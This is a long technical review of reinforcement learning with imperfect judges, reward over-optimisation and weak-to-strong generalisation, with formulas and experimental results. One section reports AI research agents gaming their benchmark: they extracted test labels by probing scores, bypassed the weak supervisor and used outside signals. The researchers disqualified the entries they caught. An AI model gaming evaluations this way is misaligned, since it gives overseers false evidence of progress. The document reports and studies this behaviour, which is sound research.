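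The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their long-run convergence rates, but those rates imply that false negatives do more harm, since the remaining error shrinks like $1/t^2$ without them and only like $1/t$ with them. Their formula for the advantage gap explains the result better. Early on, most answers are wrong, and a judge that accepts 70% of them produces highly variable rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the signal. For a model that is right 13% of the time on every problem and gives eight answers per group, as in the experiment, the gap is about 0.75 with the strict judge and 0.60 with the lenient one. The benefit of a strict judge should then fade as the model improves.

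### A grid of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran similar experiments with Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward is the share of tests that a program passes. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they flipped all the test results for its group of 16 answers together with probability $p$. Both error rates then equal $p$, so J is $1-2p$.

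Three to six models were trained at each noise level. Late in training, the average score was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 at 20% noise (a J of 0.6), 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. The 20% noise lowered the score by less than one percentage point, although the confidence interval includes a drop of almost three. The validation set has only 90 problems.

Noise that flips whole groups reverses either every comparison within a group or none of them, so the average advantage is exactly J times the clean one. When Plesner and colleagues instead flipped the results of individual answers, at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. The 0.864 figure is based on only two models.

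They also varied the two error rates separately. The table shows the best score that each run reached at any checkpoint.

| Passes turned into fails | 5% of fails turned into passes | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
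| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

Scores hold up over most of the grid and drop towards the bottom right, where J is small. But these are peak scores, nearly all from one run each, and a peak score hides any later decline. The grid also cannot show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn every pass into a fail, and a second decided whether to turn every fail into a pass. If only one of these happened, all the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing from the group. If both happened, every comparison was reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so cells that mirror each other across the diagonal should differ only by chance. They differ by up to 2.6 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review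 of research on judge errors, cites the study as advice to favour precision, but Plesner and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

The bottom right cell has a J of 0, where the theory predicts no learning, yet the model trained there scored 0.781, up from 0.487 before training. This doesn't necessarily refute the theory, because Plesner and colleagues added no noise to the −0.25 penalty for answers without a block of code. The model could therefore still learn to finish its answers and present them as code. Early answers often ran out of tokens before doing so, so learning this much could raise the score considerably.

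In the main experiment, the four models trained at 50% noise also had a J of 0 and the same penalty. They peaked at 0.599 on average but averaged 0.355 late in training, below the untrained model, and results varied hugely between runs. The grid's 0.781 is thus compatible with a threshold at zero, but it is very weak evidence about what a model can learn from a judge with no information.

The same study also tried two real judges, language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests, which were not run. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B reached a final score of 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the weak model in this pairing, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, still well above 0.487. Both judges accepted over 90% of right answers, but the small one accepted more wrong ones. Its rewards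 kept rising while the true score fell, a pattern that random noise would not produce. Each judge had only one run, and the formatting lesson may account for part of the gain here too.

### Errors that training makes more common

Errors from random flips have no pattern for the strong model to learn. But a real judge makes errors on particular kinds of answer, and if it accepts some kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common.

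Suppose that 20% of the strong model's answers are right, 4% are wrong answers that the judge always accepts, and 76% are wrong answers that it always rejects. The FPR is 4/80, or 5%, and J is high, at 0.95. The right answers and the accepted mistakes get the same reward, so GRPO promotes both. If they grow in proportion until they displace all other answers, 83% of the answers are right and 17% are accepted mistakes. The judge has not changed, but it now accepts every answer the model gives, so J is 0 and learning stops. If the accepted mistake is easier to learn than the right method, the model could end up far less accurate than this.

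Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models, which score answers on a continuous scale after training on preferences. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled data, from which they trained smaller ones of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point. The large model's score then followed

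$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, and $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for picking the best of many sampled answers, which involves no training of the language model. Both curves eventually turn down. With bigger reward models the peak was higher, so a weaker judge allowed less optimisation before it did harm. This is *reward over-optimisation*: past some point, more of the measured reward means less of the real thing.

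In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic otherwise. They added errors of each type to an otherwise perfect judge of arithmetic answers and used it to train two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, for up to 500 steps.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory predicts. So did systematic false negatives, because a model can learn to avoid whatever the judge wrongly rejects and then continue to improve. Systematic false positives were much worse. In some runs accuracy stalled below what a perfect judge achieved, and in others it collapsed almost to zero. The initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. One judge led to worse results than another that made all the same errors plus others.

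Two other measurements predicted the outcome better: how common the wrongly rewarded behaviour was at the start, and whether it tended to accompany right answers. A common behaviour that tended to accompany wrong answers caused collapse. One that tended to accompany right answers caused a plateau, because the model could adopt it and still solve the problem, but then received full reward whether or not its answer was right. Rare behaviours that accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear before they did any damage. Using a perfect judge at every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required one at every second step.

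Egashira and colleagues designed errors they could control, and real judges make messier ones. But across 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi also find that whether the model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the judge makes it. In one study they describe, a judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one. Gupta and Joshi also note that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and tolerance of noise differs between model families.

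### When natural errors do little harm

Systematic false positives do not always cause problems. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors. The original MBPP tests, about three per problem, consistently accept the same wrong programs. A later project added about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 problems, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the additional tests, and fixed the main analysis before collecting the data. About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones.

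The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward. On new problems, which Zhang scored with the additional tests, they were only 0.20 points behind, and the true gap was very probably below 0.75 points. The share of false positives among the rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in longer runs with two other small models, though for one of those two the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

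This is reassuring, but the conditions were mild. Zhang checked the false positives by hand and judged that only about half were really wrong. The others were mostly acceptable programs that the additional tests had wrongly failed, or cases where those tests were unfair. The models also gained less than 3 points from training, so a loss of 0.75 points would not have been trivial. Finally, a fixed set of tests responds only to what a program does when it runs, while a language model that reads the program may also respond to how it looks, so its errors can grow in more ways.

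A better explanation of why the mistakes stayed rare is that the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, and training did not concentrate on any one of them. In the largest cluster of such errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. When a group contained both correct programs and false positives, both earned the same reward, so the false positives had no advantage. The whole reward went to mistakes only when every accepted program was a false positive, which happened in 12–14% of the groups with any accepted program.

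*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examines another part of the independence assumption, that a judge's errors on different answers are unrelated. Averaging over a group reduces noise only if this holds. Xin applied rule-based checkers, programs that compare a final answer with a known one, to 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics questions. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By the same formula as for panels of judges, the eight answers give only as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Errors clustered most strongly for answers in complicated forms, such as square roots and intervals.

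Part of this correlation may not be due to any weakness in the checker. A checker can wrongly reject an answer only if the answer is right, so it has no chance to make that error on a question the model never gets right and eight chances on a question the model always gets right. Xin acknowledges that the figure mixes the effects of difficulty and answer form.

Correlation between a checker's errors within a group of answers is not harmful in itself. If the checker rejects all eight answers to a question because of their form, the rewards are equal, so the group is wasted but the model learns nothing wrong from it. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, flipping all the verdicts in a group together did less damage than flipping them individually. Errors are dangerous when the checker consistently rewards something wrong that the model can learn to produce more often.

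A judge's error rates can also worsen because the strong model improves. The comparison of 15 writers and judges showed that stronger writers make mistakes that are harder to spot. In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, to tell right programs from false positives without running them. When it compared one right program with one false positive by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rated the right one higher about 89% of the time. For its own programs, the figure was 62%, where guessing gives 50%. The two sets of programs differ in other ways too, so the drop is only suggestive. Still, a J measured on the strong model's first answers could overstate the judge's accuracy by the end of training, so it would be safer to measure J again during training.

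### Why a more accurate judge can teach more slowly

The evidence is mixed on whether a more accurate judge trains a better model. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse and judges with 92% or more made it better. They also describe an answer checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points, and a judge that used a checklist and trained better models than specialised reward models did, despite being less accurate.

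Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measure accuracy as the share of pairs of answers that a reward model puts in the right order. This ignores how far apart the scores are, and it can include answers that the strong model would never give. The policy gradient depends on both. It is the average of

$$\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

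over the strong model's own answers, where $\bar r(x)$ is their average reward. If all the likely answers get almost the same score, the first factor is close to zero and the model hardly moves, even if the tiny differences are all in the right order.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Making the variance a thousand times smaller therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. So training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and training with a less accurate one that produces a higher variance can be faster. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with this.

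GRPO removes part of the problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so scores of 0.51 and 0.49 have nearly the same effect as 1 and 0. This doesn't help when the rewards are identical, which is common with yes-or-no verdicts. Their variance is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of answers the judge accepts, so it is zero when the judge accepts all the answers or none of them.

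Suppose that a strong model is right 2% of the time, and that another 20% of its answers set the problem up correctly but end with a mistake. With a perfect judge and groups of eight answers, 85% of the groups contain no accepted answer and so provide no training signal. A judge that also accepts the answers with a mistake at the end is only 80% accurate, but only 14% of its groups have no difference in reward. If learning to set problems up correctly is a step towards answering them correctly, the model will probably learn faster with this judge at first. Later the judge becomes a liability, because it systematically accepts these mistakes and so training does not discourage them.

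The variance depends on the strong model as much as on the judge. Razin and colleagues show that training with the same reward model can therefore be fast for one language model and slow for another, so no ranking of judges by accuracy alone can be right for every model they might be used to train.

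## The weak-to-strong generalisation experiments

A weak model used as a judge determines which of the strong model's own answers are reinforced. A better-known line of research trains the strong model to reproduce the weak model's labels directly. This research began at OpenAI with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), and much of the later work on supervising models with weaker ones uses that paper's set-up, or at least its vocabulary.

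Burns and colleagues were motivated by safety. Developers align current models using human ratings, which works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a future model wrote a million lines of complicated code, people could not reliably check whether the code did what they had asked or was safe to run. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues used a small model to represent the people and a large one to represent the superhuman model.

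The researchers had a reason to hope that the strong model would do more than imitate its weak supervisor. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal grasp of whether code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels then only have to indicate which part of its existing knowledge the supervisor wants it to use.

### Measuring how much of the gap a student recovers

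The experiment needs three models for each task:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on ground truth. It then labels examples it has not seen.
2. The student is a large pretrained model, fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
3. The ceiling is a second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on ground truth.

Burns and colleagues summarise the three scores in the performance gap recovered,

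$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}},$$

which is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with perfect labels.

In a side experiment on images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that labels 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student was a simple classifier built on the features of a much better vision model, trained without labels. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with ground truth, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. A second student, built on a less capable vision model, reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling with ground truth was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 0.58. A higher PGR doesn't mean a better model, because PGR compares a student with what that same student could have achieved. PGR also becomes erratic when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the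 ceiling, because the small denominator magnifies noise.

### Language tasks, chess and preferences

Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on three kinds of task, using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

The first consisted of 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense and science, converted into yes-or-no questions. Students beat their supervisors on almost all of them. Even with very weak supervisors, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On many of these tasks, the largest models did about as well when prompted with five correctly labelled examples as after fine-tuning, which suggests that the relevant knowledge was fairly easy to bring out.

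In the second task, chess puzzles, the model had to name the best move in a position. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% with supervisors not much smaller than the student. A supervisor of a given size helped larger students less. Burns and colleagues improved these results by working in stages, with the smallest model labelling puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next. The same method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on the third task.

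The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two responses a person preferred. On the data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Fine-tuning the student first on the text of the responses, without the preference labels, raised that share by roughly 10–20 points. Also stopping training at the best point brought it to about 30–40%, but finding that point requires ground-truth labels, which a real user of weak labels would not have.

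The best-known result comes from a change to the training target on the language tasks, the auxiliary confidence loss. Let $f_w(x)$ be the weak model's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and let $\hat f(x)$ be the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The student trains towards the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x).$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the weak model gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student rates yes as more likely than no. Early in training, when $\alpha$ is 0.2, the target is 0.44, which still favours no, but it rises to 0.825 when $\alpha$ reaches 0.75. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. When student and supervisor were closer in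 size, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues note that the confidence loss resembles self-training, since the student learns partly from its own predictions. So the study's most impressive figure reflects the effect of this loss as well as that of the weak labels.

The basic effect also occurs with open models. EleutherAI, a research group, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss helped on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant, perhaps because the models were too small for the loss to matter. Weak-to-strong generalisation also seems to depend on what the strong model has already learned. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and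 colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints and found that the effect appears only after enough pretraining.

Relabelling the data with the trained student has worked less well. EleutherAI replaced the supervisor's labels with the student's and trained a fresh copy of the student on them, but saw no consistent improvement over two rounds. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, did something similar with models of up to 7 billion parameters on eight datasets, and the second student was worse than the first. Self-training without selection has long had this problem, and Zhou, Shen and Cheng got their best results by keeping only the weak model's correct answers.

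### When the student copies its supervisor

A student that reproduced the weak labels perfectly would have a PGR of exactly 0. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore depends on the student failing to reproduce some of the errors in those labels. Why this happens is a question for theory, but Burns and colleagues measured its extent.

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of their supervisors' errors, though larger students learned fewer. In reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the training data ended. On the language tasks, stopping training when this accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points.

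Students copy some kinds of supervisor error more than others. In one experiment with simple classifiers, the student had access to all the information the supervisor had used, and it ended up hardly better than the supervisor. When the labels contained the same number of errors placed at random, the student did far better than its labels. A more extreme test revealed the supervisor's label in every prompt by adding text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

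Burns and colleagues note that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision of stronger models. One reason is that future models will have read vast amounts of human writing and may easily predict human mistakes, while the students in these experiments had no particular practice in predicting small models' mistakes. Another is that the pretraining data probably included people solving similar tasks, but no data would show people performing superhuman ones. A strong model may also follow weak supervision only in areas the supervisor knows about, as *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) found when training goals conflicted.

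### Labelling the task or judging the answers

In a chess position where a quiet rook move wins a piece, a weak model might miss the move and capture a pawn instead. In Burns and colleagues' set-up, that capture becomes the label the student is trained on. If the student still finds the rook move, it is because it has learned from other positions that the aim is to play well.

With a weak judge, the strong model proposes several moves, which may include the rook move. Given that move, the weak model may work out why it wins. If it doesn't, training loses a good example or, in reinforcement learning, discourages a good move. But the pawn capture can enter the training data only if the strong model proposes it and the judge accepts it.

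| | Weak-to-strong generalisation | Weak judge of the strong model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the weak model labels | Examples in a fixed dataset | Answers that the strong model samples |
| Who writes what the student learns to produce | The weak model, usually as a single label or a move | The strong model |
| What the student could copy | Any of the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones | Mistakes of its own that the judge accepts |
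| What counts as success | Beating the weak model and approaching the ceiling | Beating the strong model's own starting score |

PGR can be positive even when training makes the strong model worse. Suppose a weak model scores 40%, the strong model scores 60% before training and 55% after it, and the ceiling is 70%. PGR is then 15/30, or 0.5. In self-training, the natural zero point is the strong model's starting score, and on that scale the result would be −0.5. Something similar happened in chess, where some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model without fine-tuning.

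The distinction is less clear in the language and reward-modelling tasks. Many of the yes-or-no questions are about whether a given answer is correct, so the weak model does act as a judge there. But the student too learns only to judge answers, so it becomes a stronger judge without getting better at writing them. A developer would still have to use it to train another model, a step that Burns and colleagues left out. Their reward-modelling result is therefore relevant to whether a developer should use a weak judge directly or first train a strong one on its labels. At a PGR of 10%, training the strong judge gains little.

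Some of the findings probably apply to weak judges as well. The evidence is clearest for the finding that the pattern of errors matters as much as their number, which Egashira and colleagues also found with judges in reinforcement learning. The rise and fall in accuracy also has a counterpart in reward over-optimisation. The causes differ, since a student trained on fixed labels gradually fits their errors, while a student trained against a judge finds answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In both cases, however, knowing when to stop training requires some ground truth. Both methods also need a strong model that is already partly competent, so that it can disregard wrong labels or produce right answers for the judge to accept.

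The PGR figures don't show how well a weak model would work as a judge. A weak model that cannot solve a puzzle can't provide useful labels for it but might still recognise the solution, so low PGR is not evidence against using it as a judge. High PGR is not much evidence in favour either, because the labels in these experiments stay fixed, whereas a model in reinforcement learning keeps writing new answers and can find wrong ones that the judge accepts. Burns and colleagues list this as an open question about their own reward models. The confidence loss doesn't transfer directly, because it needs a single prediction to round up or down, which a written solution doesn't provide. The nearest equivalent is agreement among several sampled answers.

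### Handing the problem to AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used weak-to-strong supervision to test whether AI can do alignment research. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better training methods, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Some of the test data came from different datasets than the training data.

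Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents then worked in parallel, each with its own sandbox and a vague starting direction. They shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97. Several of their better methods used the strong model's own predictions or internal representations to find and discount doubtful weak labels.

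Because submissions were unlimited, the 0.97 partly reflects selecting whatever happened to score well on the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports results for judging whether mathematics answers and computer programs are correct. With some retuning but no other changes, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned methods scored about half as much. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code.

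In a trial on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the agents' methods improved the prediction of preferences by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls it the most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues report in their more detailed account that it had reached a PGR of 0.78, so nobody seems to have tried the 0.97 method at that scale. The researchers attribute the small gain to the way they asked Sonnet's base model for its own preferences, which produced a signal too weak to correct any labels. That explanation is plausible, but it also shows how much the method depends on the strong model already having usable preferences.

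The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer to each question was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs against tests they had written, or worked out which model had written each program and how reliable that model was. Some extracted test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and they disqualified the entries they caught.

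The first of these tricks, majority voting, is a fine way to improve a model, but it is cheating in an experiment meant to test weak supervision. It makes the supervision look effective when the weak model has contributed nothing. The same confusion can arise in any study that combines a weak model with other signals and reports only the final score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) has since extended the approach to problems such as deception and sycophancy, again measuring success with fixed benchmarks.

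### Transferring what training changed

Several methods from 2026 take something other than labels from the small model. Reinforcement learning is expensive on a large model, which has to write a great many answers. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, run it on a small model instead and then transfer the change it produced. Their method, Direct-OPD, lets the large model write and gives each candidate next token $v$ the reward

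$$r(v) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(v \mid s)},$$

where $s$ is the text so far, and the two probabilities are those that the small model gives to the token after and before its training. Tokens that training made more probable earn a positive reward, and a penalty keeps the large model close to where it started. For a whole response the sum of these rewards is the quantity $h(y)$ from DPO, which Tao and Li's annotator used to choose between two responses.

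The change can be useful even when the small model is not worth imitating. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 56.7% of the 2024 AIME competition problems, compared with 51.3% for a trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Imitating the teacher lowered the larger model's score to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. Direct-OPD also raised Qwen3-4B's score from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer took about four hours on eight graphics processors.

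The small teacher model in these experiments had been trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on checking answers. The signal it passes to the large model therefore largely reflects those rewards and is little evidence of the teacher's own ability to judge. The signal is also less reliable on text unlike anything the teacher would write. Training on longer answers moved the large model further towards the change that reinforcement learning had made in the teacher, but gave lower accuracy. A higher average reward did not reliably go with better results.

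Follow-up work has refined the idea. *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also looks at the small model halfway through its training and gives less weight to changes that the second half reversed, which added 1.6 to 2.2 points on mathematics. However, its teacher was weak only in size, averaging 56% on mathematics after its training, while the larger students started at 26–28%. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses the small model's change only to strengthen parts of the update that the large model's own rewards already support. This speeds up learning but still requires a way to check the large model's answers.

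*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of what weak models can contribute. In one experiment, the researchers took the difference between the predictions of two untuned models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and added it to the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter model. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model towards the result. Both small models were worse than the large one, and the method used no correct answers, but the large model's average score still rose from 17.0% to 23.0% on mathematics and from 57.6% to 58.8% on code.

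## Why a model can outperform the labels it was trained on

A student inherits only the errors that it can represent and that training leads it to learn, so two equally accurate sets of labels can produce very different students. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 10% of them wrong. If the errors are random, nothing in the text predicts them, and a student that doesn't memorise individual reviews will mostly learn the correct rule. If the errors instead come from labelling every review that contains "horrible" as negative, including those that praise a horror film, the student can easily learn to do the same.

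### Misfit and gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this idea exact for models that predict a number, such as a score for an answer. Their student is a pretrained model with frozen internal features, and fine-tuning fits only a simple function, typically a last linear layer, on top of them. Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the weak model's labels and $s$ the student's predictions after training, and let $\lVert a-b\rVert^2$ be the mean squared difference between two functions over all inputs. Then

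$$\lVert s-f\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert g-f\rVert^2 - \lVert s-g\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the *misfit*, the disagreement that remains between the student and the labels it trained on. The student's error is smaller than the labeller's by at least this amount.

The result holds for any weak model if three conditions are met. First, the set of functions available to the student must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its members, as the set of linear functions does. Second, the set must contain the true function. Third, training must find the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels in squared error.

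The proof uses the fact that the student's function $s$ is the point of the set closest to $g$. Because the set is convex and contains $f$, the straight line from $s$ to $f$ lies inside it, and a small step along that line cannot bring the student closer to $g$. The angle at $s$ between the directions to $g$ and to $f$ is therefore at least 90 degrees. It follows that the squared distance from $g$ to $f$ is at least the sum of the squared distances from $s$ to $g$ and from $s$ to $f$, which is the inequality above. For an unrestricted linear layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the gain equals the misfit.

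For example, a weak model that scores answers might overrate long answers and, to a lesser degree, answers with bullet points. Suppose these two features are uncorrelated, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's error is twice the length plus once the bullet points. The error vector is then (2, 1), and the mean squared error is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. A student whose features represent length but not bullet points learns only the length bias, so its mean squared error is 4 and its misfit is 1. A student whose features represent bullet points but not length has a mean squared error of 1 and a misfit of 4.

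Both students in this example can express the truth. If they can't, a student trained on ground truth would still have some squared error $A$, and

$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{inherited error}, \qquad \text{gain} = \text{filtered error} - A.$$

Li and Cai (2026) work through a case with the same numbers and $A = 2$ in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. The labels have an error of 5, and the student's error is either 3 or 6, depending on which part of the label error it filters out.

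Disagreement with the labels is a good sign only if the student can represent the true function. Charikar and colleagues showed this by training a small network on the labels of a large one. The student's disagreement with the labels then matched its loss in accuracy rather than a gain. The same thing happened with a 2-layer teacher and an 8-layer student when they cut the pretraining data sharply, because the student then learned worse features than the teacher.

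In one test of the theorem, on a dataset of molecular properties, eight weak models each labelled data to train a copy of the same student model. The student's error should be at most the labeller's error minus the misfit, but the actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 above that bound because real data meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. The calculated bounds still identified the best of the eight trained students. Their practical use is limited, however, because calculating them requires the weak model's true error, and anyone with the ground truth to measure that could measure the students' errors directly.

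*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to classification with cross-entropy loss, replacing the squared misfit with a KL divergence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticizes such analyses because they often assume that the student can represent the truth, without explaining why a larger student is usually needed.

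### Why a more capable student does not copy everything

A larger model can represent more of the truth than the weak model that labeled its data, but it can also represent more of the weak model's errors. It can outperform its labels only if those errors are harder to learn than the truth. Pretraining can make them harder to learn by giving the larger model features that suit the task better than they suit the errors. Limits on training can have the same effect.

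*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, in which a wider network counts as stronger. For a simple type of target and a suitable stopping time, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. With other stopping times or more complicated targets, the improvement can be smaller or vanish.

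Limiting the amount of weakly labelled data can serve the same purpose as early stopping. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied linear regression in which teacher and student are the same kind of model and neither stops training early. The student beats the teacher only if the number of pseudo-labels is in an intermediate range. With too few, it gets too little signal, and with too many, it reproduces the teacher's noise. More weak labels can therefore make a student worse even when the extra labels are as accurate as the rest.

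Such a limit cannot supply what the labels lack altogether. In the linear model of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student copies all of the teacher's error along the directions it learns and suppresses the teacher's noise along the others, but anything the teacher cannot express caps the student's performance. Yao and colleagues derive a similar result for a simple non-linear model, where the student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the teacher's systematic error.

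### Correction by neighbouring examples

Most labels in self-training are categories, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and these have a different explanation. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts from the idea that a good student treats similar examples alike. If a wrongly labelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student cannot fit the wrong label without getting the neighbours wrong too.

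In one example, a weak model labels 100 positive film reviews, made up of 20 groups of five paraphrases, and wrongly labels 20 of the reviews negative. A student trained on these labels gives paraphrases the same label. If each group has one wrong label, the student fits the labels best by calling all five reviews positive, because it then disagrees with one label per group instead of four. It makes no errors, although 20% of its training labels were wrong. If the 20 wrong labels instead fill four whole groups, the student can fit every label, and it copies all 20 errors.

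The *expansion* condition separates these cases. It requires the correctly labelled examples to have neighbours throughout the wrongly labelled ones, so that no large block of errors is isolated. The condition covers every sizeable set of correctly labelled examples that the student might get right and treat consistently. If such a set contains a share $p$ of the correctly labelled examples in its class, its neighbours must include a share of at least $c\,p$ of the wrongly labelled ones. In the paraphrase example, $c$ is 1 when the errors are spread out and 0 when they fill whole groups.

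Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong labels in a class, which must be below one half. For a student that always treats neighbours alike and fits the labels reasonably well, Lang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

The student is guaranteed to be more accurate than its labels if its disagreement with them is below $\tfrac{3}{2}c\,\alpha$. A more general version of the theorem also covers a student that treats most neighbours alike most of the time.

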